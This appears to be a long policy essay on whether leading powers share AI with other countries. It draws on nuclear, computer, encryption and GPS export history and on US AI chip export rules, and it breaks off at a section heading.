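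To exploit a hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that can compel the company running it. The European Union had influence over SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions, but its financial regulation was too fragmented to exploit that influence. It acted only when all its members agreed on formal sanctions, under American prodding. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States could spy on internet traffic partly because it could legally demand foreigners' records from technology companies, but it had no way to make those companies cut foreigners off. It had found a way to do this for AI models by June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them.

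Hosting a model for other countries can give a leading power information about them and leverage over them. A foreign ministry that uses an American model sends its questions to an American company, and those questions can reveal which negotiations it is preparing for or which software it is trying to fix. If the law lets Washington demand those records, it can learn what the ministry is worried about. Washington can also end the service almost at once, which reassures it that the ministry will behave but gives the ministry a reason to worry about relying on an American model.

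Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a leading power could use access to AI to pressure weaker states. It could restrict a technology that markets would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or it could supply AI on generous terms until the recipient's public services depend on it, then threaten to withdraw it.

Customers can protect themselves by keeping a backup, such as a weaker model on their own computers. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country 50, and a backup that prevents the whole loss costs 5 a year. The backup is worth buying once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 10% a year. If the backup is weaker and prevents only 30 of the 50, the threshold rises to about 17%. Free model weights lower the threshold by making the backup cheaper. Each time a provider cuts someone off, other customers raise their estimate of the risk, and a backup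 becomes worth buying for some of them.

Farrell and Newman report early signs of this in other industries. After the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chip makers. When Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Putin had an interest in saying this, and in 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that Europe's attempts to get around American finance might have little effect in the short term. In the long run, they were more concerned about allies than adversaries, because allies control other hubs or could credibly build them.

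Leverage over AI models may weaken faster than leverage over payments. A bank can't leave SWIFT for a system that no other bank uses, but a ministry can change models without waiting for anyone else. It stays mostly because of the model's quality and the cost of rebuilding its software. Farrell and Newman exclude the oil market from their theory because it has many suppliers and no single point of control. Frontier AI is not yet like that, since a customer who uses Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still depends on the US government. Good models from a second country would make the AI market more like the oil market.

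Some governments have started looking for substitutes anyway. Canada has a Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, and Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* says the American export drive "adds fuel to the sovereign AI fire". If so, a government's efforts to sell more AI abroad can make its customers nervous.

### Aid and fairness

Many advocates of sharing care more about people who would otherwise be left out than about what the leader gains. Dennis and colleagues define international benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up access abroad to AI's economic or social benefits. They distinguish three motives: helping poorer countries grow, letting them develop and regulate technology for themselves, and serving the geopolitical aims of leading powers. A leader can share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money.

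These aims can conflict. Subsidised access to an American model may help a poor country's economy while making it more dependent. Chips and training for local engineers do more for its independence, but are harder for a leading power to accept. Cash is the most flexible, since the country can also spend it on things unrelated to AI.

Their recommendations are modest. They suggest that leading powers, companies and international bodies start at once on internet infrastructure and on narrow AI applications for health care, farming and public services. This is sensible development policy, since about a third of the world lacks reliable internet access, but a leader could do all of this without giving anyone a frontier model. Their other recommendations are for governments to create a forum to work out anything more ambitious, and to give poorer countries a larger part in AI governance. Of seven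 recent AI initiatives outside the United Nations, the G7 countries had joined all and 118 countries had joined none.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, make the moral case. Both work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They begin with the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for over a century while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let every car maker use its three-point seat belt for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, and give five arguments:

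- **Human rights.** People have a right to essentials such as food, health and education, and technology is often the best available way to provide them. This argument is strong where needs are unmet and runs out once they are met.
- **Beneficence.** Someone who can do enormous good at little cost ought to do it. Frontier models are expensive, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small relative to the possible benefit.
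- **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Sharing technology is a way to reduce that unfairness, though philosophers disagree about whether unfairness alone creates a duty.
- **Shared knowledge.** AI developers draw on centuries of earlier science and on the present work of teachers, miners and many others. Nobody can measure each contribution, so the practical way to repay them is to spread the benefits to everyone.
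- **The world economy.** Trade and property rules favour rich countries, and those who profit from unjust rules should help to repair the damage.

A realist would attack the second argument. A government that believes its lead protects it from destruction will not see losing that lead as minor, however much others benefit.

But a leading power could accept all five of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments and still keep its model weights at home, meeting its obligations through cheap services or cash. They reject any claim to exclusive benefit but allow inventors a larger share. They also accept limits on spreading knowledge that could do serious harm, treat the right to benefit as separate from any right to govern the technology, and leave open how the benefit should reach people.

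Governments have so far spent little on giving other countries access to AI. Dennis and colleagues mention an American partnership that pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries, and an export bank that approved nearly $8 million over almost four years to help foreign customers buy American AI.

### Does sharing stop at the strategic gap?

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, think benefit sharing is more likely to reinforce the power of the United States and China, as another form of soft-power rivalry, than to do much for the countries it is supposed to help. In their view, fairness "barely influences decision-making". In global health, poorer countries provide genetic material for research but usually do not get the resulting products in return. The United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, yet most countries still lag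 far behind in using space technology.

Two precedents in a short essay can't settle the matter. But Dennis and colleagues, who are much more hopeful, concede the central point when they write that benefit sharing may be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. On this view, leading powers will share generously until sharing would narrow their lead over the recipient. A programme that gives AI tutors to a million schoolchildren isn't evidence against this view, because it doesn't bring the children's government any closer to training a frontier model.

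The sceptics are probably right about power, but recipients can still gain a lot. A good diagnostic model helps a clinic treat its patients better even if the model runs on servers in Virginia, and for many countries that matters more than how far they are behind the frontier.

### Which motives explain which gifts?

| What the giver offers | Reasons to offer it | Main reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
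| A share of the revenue | Fairness, or paying a follower not to race | Voters and shareholders want the money |
| Hosted access | Revenue, market share, allied defence, standards and leverage | Leaks, and chips that could be training new models |
| Chips | Revenue and market share, with conditions at the time of sale | The buyer may train a competitor or resell them |
| Model weights | Aid, market share for a developer that is behind, or an ally's need to run the model itself | The giver loses most of its leverage |
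| Knowledge of how to train a model | Aid to countries that want technological independence | The recipient can become a rival |
| A vote or veto over development | Calming a rival that might race or attack | The giver may have to stop its own work |

Hosted access serves nearly every self-interested motive for sharing AI, and it serves most of them better than any other form of access. Chip sales come second. They bring in a lot of revenue immediately, and the United States has used them to build partnerships such as the Pax Silica alliance, but the seller has less leverage after delivery.

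A leader with the best model has few selfish reasons to give away its weights. A developer that is behind has more, since free weights can take customers from a better product that costs money, which may be partly why Chinese companies publish theirs. A leader might also plausibly share weights with a close ally whose armed forces can't send secrets to a foreign data centre or risk losing the connection during a war.

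Sharing know-how is even harder to explain. Dennis and colleagues list university partnerships, research grants and training centres, and mention a laboratory in Nairobi that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 are setting up for local developers. Such programmes mostly teach people to adapt and use AI. The methods for training a frontier model are among a company's most valuable secrets, and seeking revenue or market share gives it no reason to teach them to a possible competitor.

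The only strong selfish reason for a leading power to share control is fear of what a rival might do without a share. Allies can offer money and resources in return for a say, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists joint decision-making among the drawbacks of a joint project for the United States. If the partners decided by consensus, the United States could need every partner's agreement before it trained its next model.

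## What did leading powers do with earlier strategic technologies?

The United States has given a partner a veto before. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which barred either country from using an atomic bomb against anyone without the other's consent. The British veto lasted less than five years. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology governments thought could decide a war. Generals worried less about computers, encryption and satellite navigation, but these technologies had large civilian markets, as AI does.

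### Britain and the bomb

Britain was initially ahead in developing the atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. By 1941 Britain had the world's first project to design one. When Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that October, the British held back, partly because they doubted that Americans could keep a secret. Within a year the Americans had overtaken them. John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". The Americans no longer needed it much, and they cut the flow of information to Britain.

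The Quebec Agreement restored the partnership on American terms. The two countries pooled their resources and promised not to share information with others without mutual consent, and Britain accepted an American veto over its commercial use of atomic energy after the war. British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, so secrets shared with a trusted ally did reach the rival.

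In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed, without telling Congress, to keep cooperating on atomic research after the war. In August 1946 Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred sharing American weapons secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had made legislators more nervous about leaks, and most of them still did not know about the 1944 agreement. Roosevelt's promise did not bind his successor or Congress. In January 1948 Britain also gave up its veto over American use of the bomb in exchange for limited technical information.

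After the refusal, a British cabinet committee decided in January 1947 to build a bomb alone, and Britain tested it on 3 October 1952. British leaders hoped the test would persuade the United States to renew the partnership, but within a month the United States had tested a far more powerful hydrogen device. In the late 1950s the United States let British aircraft carry American bombs, but kept the bombs in American custody unless war broke out. Full sharing resumed only in July 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested its own working hydrogen bomb design. Congress changed the law to allow the exchange of weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress by itself, a condition only Britain met.

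The United States refused to share when Britain had the most to gain, and agreed once refusing protected very little. Grieco's formula predicts this pattern if the United States minded even a close ally's gains, although fear of spies explains the 1946 law at least as well.

### An offer to give up the bomb

While Congress was shutting Britain out, the Truman administration was offering to hand nuclear technology over to an international body. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had reported in March 1946 that the same mines and plants serve both power stations and bombs. It therefore wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto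 them.

The plan would have taken effect in stages. The authority would first survey uranium deposits everywhere, including in the Soviet Union. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed reversing the order, so that states would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months before arranging controls. The Soviets also refused to give up their veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement and went no further.

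The Baruch and Gromyko plans put the steps in different orders, but each required one side to trust the other when it was most vulnerable. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would open their territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs and could change its mind about giving them up. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs with no means of checking what Moscow was building. Even after a completed handover, American scientists would have known how to make more. Better drafting would not have solved this commitment problem.

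*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics, but they think influential people in Washington genuinely considered giving up the nuclear monopoly. Both views have some merit. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations, and Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb the previous August, so it is hard to think of terms he would have accepted.

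The offer is the closest a leading power has come to giving up such a weapon. When it was made, some of Truman's advisers, led by Henry Stimson, believed the secret was basically scientific and nobody could keep it for long. They were right, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A government gives up less by trading away a monopoly it expects to lose soon.

### Moscow, Paris and their customers

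In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype nuclear bomb and technical data. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that from 1958 to 1960 the Soviet Union supplied key parts for two plants, one to enrich uranium by concentrating its uranium-235 and one to reprocess used reactor fuel by extracting its plutonium. Soviet leaders partly wanted to help China deter an American attack after the 1958 crisis over Taiwan. But they were also becoming uneasy about a nuclear-armed neighbour, and in June 1959, while negotiating a test ban with the Americans and British, they refused to deliver the prototype. They recalled their experts the following year. China still tested a bomb in October 1964. By the late 1960s, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb*, the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China's nuclear arsenal.

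France was more consistent. From the late 1950s until 1965 it built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let them watch French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. Both countries regarded Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt as an enemy because it led the Arab coalition against Israel and backed the rebels in French Algeria. The United States strongly opposed an Israeli bomb, but by the time its intelligence agencies understood how much France had done, it had few ways left to stop Israel.

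Recipients also became suppliers. China gave Pakistan a bomb design and weapons-grade uranium in the 1980s. In return, Pakistan shared knowledge of advanced centrifuges that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had stolen in Europe. Pakistan then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. When Moscow helped Beijing in 1958, it is unlikely to have expected that Libya would receive a bomb design two transfers later.

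### Reactors instead of bombs

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology with other countries, a plan that became known as Atoms for Peace. They would get reactors, fuel and training if they used them peacefully and accepted checks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this into a general bargain. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate about disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and the treaty confirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

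As part of the bargain, the United States also promised to defend its allies with its own nuclear weapons, and it stationed some in Europe for allied aircraft to carry in a war. Americans keep custody of these bombs, much as the owner of a hosted model keeps the weights. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) calls such guarantees crucial in dissuading Cold War allies from building their own bombs, but also argues that they made American nuclear strategy more aggressive.

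The United States could instead have armed friendly countries with nuclear weapons. Dalton (2026) traces the American objection to an essay by an official named Foster, who argued that this would make sense only if the United States could choose exactly which countries got the bomb and could stay out of any war in which they might use it. The idea still resurfaces occasionally. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* attributes the renewed debate over it in 2026 partly to the earlier writings of Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, who has since said the United States would "strenuously oppose" it.

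Reactors were an imperfect substitute because much of the same equipment serves both civilian and military purposes. In the 1960s, the United States gave Iran a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to run it (Fuhrmann, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*). Later American agreements were stricter. Deals with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later with Taiwan required the partner not to make nuclear fuel (Cleary, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*). A country on those terms gets electricity but stays dependent on foreign fuel, which is roughly the nuclear equivalent of hosted access to AI.

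Rivals agreed on this arrangement more easily than on the Baruch Plan. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both preferred that no more countries get nuclear weapons. The treaty required neither superpower to give up anything to the other.

### Who helps whom?

Kroenig collected cases of what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance: help designing or building a bomb, supplies of large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. At least two sources had to confirm each case. His study of suppliers, *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), uses data from 1951 to 2000. The possible suppliers were states that had nuclear weapons or had mastered part of the process of making nuclear fuel, and the possible recipients were all states without the bomb.

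He found three patterns:

- A state is less likely to help a country that it has the power to invade. A bomb in that country's hands would take away the option of invading, or of threatening to.
- It is more likely to help a country with which it shares an enemy, because the bomb will then constrain the enemy.
- It is less likely to help anyone if it depends on a superpower for protection, because superpowers lose freedom of action wherever the bomb spreads and press their clients not to spread it.

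Economic motives had no clear effect on whether states gave other countries nuclear help. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) adds that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to give it.

Kroenig lists twelve recipients of nuclear help. France helped five of them, China and Pakistan three each, and the Soviet Union, Italy and West Germany one each. The United States helped none, as the theory predicts for a country that can send troops almost anywhere. But the data leave out American sharing with Britain, which was probably the most generous of all, because Britain already had the bomb in 1958 and so couldn't count as a recipient. The Soviet Union also fits the theory less well, because it helped China even though it could have invaded it. The help ended when Soviet worries about China outweighed the two countries' interest in opposing a common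 enemy.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig estimated how much sensitive assistance raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year. The analysis used data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. Assistance raised the risk by 711%, to about eight times its previous level. Among the 18 countries actively trying to build a bomb, it raised the risk by 338%.

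These estimates are imprecise because only nine countries acquired the bomb in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such help. Kroenig's standard error implies a 95% range from roughly twice to 28 times the risk. The result held when he dropped each of the three countries in turn, and the estimated effect grew when he compared recipients with similar countries that got no help. But a government that works hard to find a supplier is probably also more determined to finish the bomb, and his variables don't include determination.

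The main criticism of his account of suppliers is that it neglects money. Strategic Studies Quarterly's reviewer thinks North Korea helped Syria mainly for cash, and notes that payments held Khan's network together even if Pakistan's leaders also saw strategic benefits. A theory in which governments make the decisions also doesn't explain private smugglers well. The criticism weakens his claim about why suppliers help more than his claim about which countries refuse to, since none of these examples involves a supplier selling a bomb to a country it might want to invade.

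Fuhrmann asked the same question about civilian technology in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), using more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. Two countries were more likely to sign an agreement if they were allies, shared an enemy or were both democracies, and less likely if they were in military conflict with each other. Countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian help, and countries that had legally renounced them were less likely to, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises those countries help. Ten cases that his model failed to predict suggested that oil producers might get more help and that new suppliers might behave differently, but further tests supported neither idea.

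Strategy therefore shaped even ordinary reactor sales. In both sets of data, a common enemy encouraged sharing, and it is a better predictor of sharing than friendship in general. The United States and the Soviet Union offered reactors to many countries, but each helped only one with the bomb itself. The United States helped Britain, and the Soviet Union helped China.

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) finds that selling reactors also spread nuclear weapons. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Fuhrmann counts training scientists as civilian help, since it gives a country people with skills that a weapons programme could use. Kroenig, one of four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in *International Security*, disagreed, having found no sign that less sensitive civilian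 help spreads nuclear weapons.

The most thorough challenge came from Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller counted countries with power reactors instead of agreements, partly because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed power agreements but never began a reactor. Twenty-eight countries with power reactors running or under construction never pursued the bomb. In an average year between 1954 and 2000, 0.51% of countries with such reactors started a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% of the others, but the higher figure comes from only about four programmes. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds were only 40% higher for countries with reactors, and he could not distinguish the effect from zero. A substantial industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven.

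Miller's explanation is political. A country that builds reactors attracts inspectors and spies, so others are more likely to notice a secret weapons programme. It also has more to lose from sanctions if it relies on foreign fuel and parts. Miller and Fuhrmann measured different things, so both could be right. Miller admits that his tests might miss a real effect because there were so few programmes. Still, his results suggest that sharing can be fairly safe for the leader if the recipient keeps depending on foreign supplies and stays easy to monitor.

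### Computers and CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. It operated without a treaty. Its members, which came to include Japan and most of NATO, met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, and any member could block another's request for an exception. For computers, the lists mainly set limits on performance, so members could export only slower machines to the bloc.

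The controls probably delayed the Soviet Union but did not cut it off from the technology. Soviet-bloc engineers copied IBM's System/360, first delivered in 1965, and produced their own versions in the early 1970s. By then American companies were selling better computers, so the Soviet bloc stayed about a generation behind.

How strictly the export rules applied depended on politics. In the 1980s Washington and its allies made it easier for China to buy advanced technology, even though its government was still communist, because China was by then also hostile to Moscow. They became stricter again after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

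Export limits based on computer performance inevitably become outdated as ordinary computers get faster. If desktops double in speed every two years, a limit set at 32 times the speed of a desktop will apply to desktops ten years later. In 1999, Apple advertised its new Power Mac with pictures of tanks because the machine was fast enough to fall under American export limits for some countries. Officials had to keep raising the limits to avoid restricting office equipment.

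CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its members dissolved it in March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia from the start, replaced it two years later. Its members still agree on lists of goods to control, but none can veto another's exports.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Longer keys are harder to guess because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Until 1996 American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could generally export only software with keys of up to 40 bits. American customers could use 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possibilities. Foreign customers therefore got working software with encryption that American intelligence agencies could break.

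Other people could soon break 40-bit keys too. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in about eight days, using idle time on some 120 computers. A foreign bank had little reason to buy American software with that weakness if it could get stronger software elsewhere. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

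Encryption code was also hard to confine. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally take out of the country and scan. Other programmers argued in court, with some success, that publishing code was free speech.

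In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed companies to export consumer encryption of any strength, after a single technical review, to all but a few embargoed countries. Software companies had lobbied for this for years, and online shopping had strengthened their case because customers abroad needed secure payments too. The government gave up the restriction because it was reducing American companies' sales and no longer did much to keep strong encryption from anyone, not because it had become more willing to trust foreigners with secrets.

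### Satellite navigation

The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own use. In 1983 Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people, and Ronald Reagan promised that civilians everywhere could use GPS for free. But from 1990 the military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, while American forces had an accurate encrypted signal.

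The errors inconvenienced even the US government. During the Gulf War the military switched them off because its own troops were short of military receivers and had to use civilian ones. The Coast Guard also began spending money to counteract the errors the military was adding. It used receivers at known locations to measure the errors and broadcast corrections to ships.

Bill Clinton ended the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, and civilian receivers became up to ten times more accurate overnight. By then the US military could deny the signal in a particular region during a conflict, so it had less need to degrade it everywhere. It also kept its own encrypted signal. American companies wanted to sell more receivers, and Europe was planning a rival system, Galileo. Europe built Galileo anyway, and China completed its BeiDou system in 2020, because neither wanted to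 rely on satellites that another country could switch off.

### What ended each restriction

| Technology | Holder | Recipient | What the holder withheld | What ended or eased the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1946–58 | United States | Britain | Weapon designs | Britain's own bombs, and Sputnik |
| Nuclear weapons, 1957–60 | Soviet Union | China | The prototype, then all further help | Nothing, and China finished alone |
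| Nuclear weapons, until 1965 | France | Israel | Little | There was little to end |
| Nuclear power, since 1953 | United States and other suppliers | Dozens of countries | Weapons, and often fuel-making | Still in force |
| Computers, 1949–94 | CoCom members | Soviet bloc and China | The fastest machines | The Soviet collapse, and faster ordinary computers |
| Encryption, until 2000 | American companies | Foreign customers | Long keys | Foreign products, copying and lost sales |
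| Satellite navigation, 1990–2000 | US military | Anyone with a receiver | Accuracy | Corrections, rival systems and a way to deny the signal locally |

Leading powers usually relaxed a restriction because the recipient or someone else had already found a way around it, or because they had found a less burdensome way to protect what they cared about. They seldom did so simply to be kind. The time this took varied a lot. Britain needed six years after the 1946 law to test its own bomb, while the errors in the GPS signal lasted ten years.

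### How well does AI fit?

It is easy to read too much into historical comparisons like these. Hatz reports that Ord warns we cannot see from history what would have happened otherwise, and that Zaidi and Dafoe warn about learning from a single case. It is more useful to ask which parts of AI resemble which technology.

**Ownership.** The United States government built the atomic bomb and the GPS satellites, so it could decide what to do with them. Private companies made the computers and encryption software, and their lobbying helped loosen the rules. AI developers also want foreign customers, but the leading ones gain little by giving away their model weights, so they are likely to push only for permission to sell access. Encryption companies sold copies of their software, so their interests were closer to those of foreign users.

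*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques using materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. Knowing the techniques is not enough to copy the technology. Kroenig notes that Iraq spent a decade and many billions of dollars trying one method of enriching uranium after another, and that Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working. Model weights are more like the encryption software PGP, because a stolen copy works as well as the original. But running them for millions of users takes a great many chips, and training a successor takes skills that people learn mostly by doing it. Chips are therefore AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, which is why several proposals for controlling AI concentrate on them. Sastry and colleagues, cited by Hatz, point out that chips are harder to detect because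 they aren't radioactive, and that released weights have no real nuclear equivalent.

**Civilian value.** Suppliers could often separate peaceful uses from military ones. Power stations run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, while bombs need about 90%, and GPS has separate civilian and military signals. Encryption couldn't be divided this way because banks and spies could use the same software, so the government could only weaken it for everyone. AI is closer to encryption. Developers can block requests about cyberattacks, but a company defending its own network sends many of the same requests. Foreign customers would accept a weaker model only until someone offered them a stronger one, as happened with 40-bit encryption keys.

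Strategic technologies differ in how easily their use can be monitored. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, and inspectors can count fuel rods. GPS satellites broadcast to everyone, so their owner cannot tell who is using the signal. The owner of a hosted AI model can see every request and refuse further ones, which is more control than the holder of any of these earlier technologies had. Once the model's weights are abroad, their use is about as hard to monitor as that of encryption software.

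Leading powers therefore have more reason to offer hosted access than they had to share most of these technologies, and at least as much reason to restrict exports of the weights as the United States had for encryption with long keys. The record also suggests they would lift those restrictions once a foreign model of the same quality is free to download, because a ban would then mostly drive away customers. If the leader's model can do something that no foreign model can, and officials think it matters in a war, they are likely to withhold it even from Britain, as Congress withheld the bomb in 1946.

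## How does the United States decide which countries get AI chips?

Most American decisions about sharing AI have concerned chips, not models. The United States has changed its rules on who can buy AI chips several times since October 2022, and the Biden and Trump administrations sorted countries differently. Both tried to keep the best chips away from China. Other countries' access has come to depend on how likely the chips are to end up being used by Chinese companies, and on what the buyer can offer in return.

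### Why start with chips?

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan produces 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region has over 65% of the world market.

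The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to chips made abroad, including in Taiwan. If a chip was made with American technology, sending it to certain buyers requires an American licence, as if it were being exported from the United States. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment or software, so the rule can apply to almost all advanced chips.

Chips are also easier to control than models because training a large model takes so many of them. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 calculations, a threshold that American officials used in 2025 to identify the largest models. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 calculations a second, but in practice manages perhaps 40% of that. Training would then take 2.9 million chip-days, or 100 days on 29,000 chips. In servers that hold eight chips and weigh 130 kilograms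 each, those chips would weigh about 470 tonnes, while a thief could carry the finished model out on one hard drive.

Smuggling chips in smaller lots is still practical. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide partly because few officials check where chips are a year after delivery.

### From one country to the whole world

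On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, and it normally refused the licence. It also restricted sales of the machines used to make such chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce them.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the processing power of its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. A year later the government dropped the limit on data speed and tightened the limits on processing power. It also began requiring licenses for exports to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, from which chips might reach China. Nvidia then designed a slower chip for Chinese customers, the H20.

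In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put every country into one of three groups.

| Group | Members | Chips they could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit |
| Everyone else | Over 100, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Emirates | About 50,000 H100s, or the equivalent, per country through 2027 |
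| Countries under a US arms embargo | About two dozen, including China, Russia and Iran | In practice, none |

The cap on the middle group had several exceptions. Each buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's cap. A government that adopted American-style export and security rules could double its country's cap. A company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 H100s over two years. American cloud companies could build data centres in these countries if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

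The training run described above would take more than four and a half years with 1,700 chips and about two months with 50,000. So a middle-group country that put its whole allowance in one place could have trained one model that was very large by the standards of early 2025, but it would have had trouble keeping up after that.

The rule was also the first American export control on model weights. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations to anyone outside close allies. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open one. The encryption rules after 2000 were based on the same reasoning.

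The rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle group. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) notes that the group also included India, which Washington had been courting for years. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal it until 16 November 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

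### Packages for friends, and a bargain with the Gulf

The Trump administration's alternative was to sell more. Under the July 2025 order on "full-stack" exports, groups of companies propose complete AI systems for foreign customers, and the government selects some proposals and supports them with loans and diplomacy. Most customers will have little to contribute to these systems. Bhandari finds that India, for example, does modestly at nearly every layer of the AI stack and gets its processing power from Nvidia and Google chips, though Indian companies are among the top suppliers of backup power systems for data centres.

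The largest deals were with the Gulf states, which have money and cheap energy. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to eventually draw 5 gigawatts of electricity. Reuters reported that the preliminary terms allowed the Emirates up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That yearly limit is ten times the total the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed through 2027. A fifth of the chips would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies' data centres in the country.

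In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to align their security rules with American ones to prevent chips from being diverted. G42 had already removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei to win an investment from Microsoft in 2024.

The licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The Elcano Royal Institute lists the Emirates among the places through which smugglers had moved chips to China, so the risk of chips reaching China was known. Washington chose to manage it with conditions and American operators because what the United States would get in return was unusually valuable.

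### Selling to the rival

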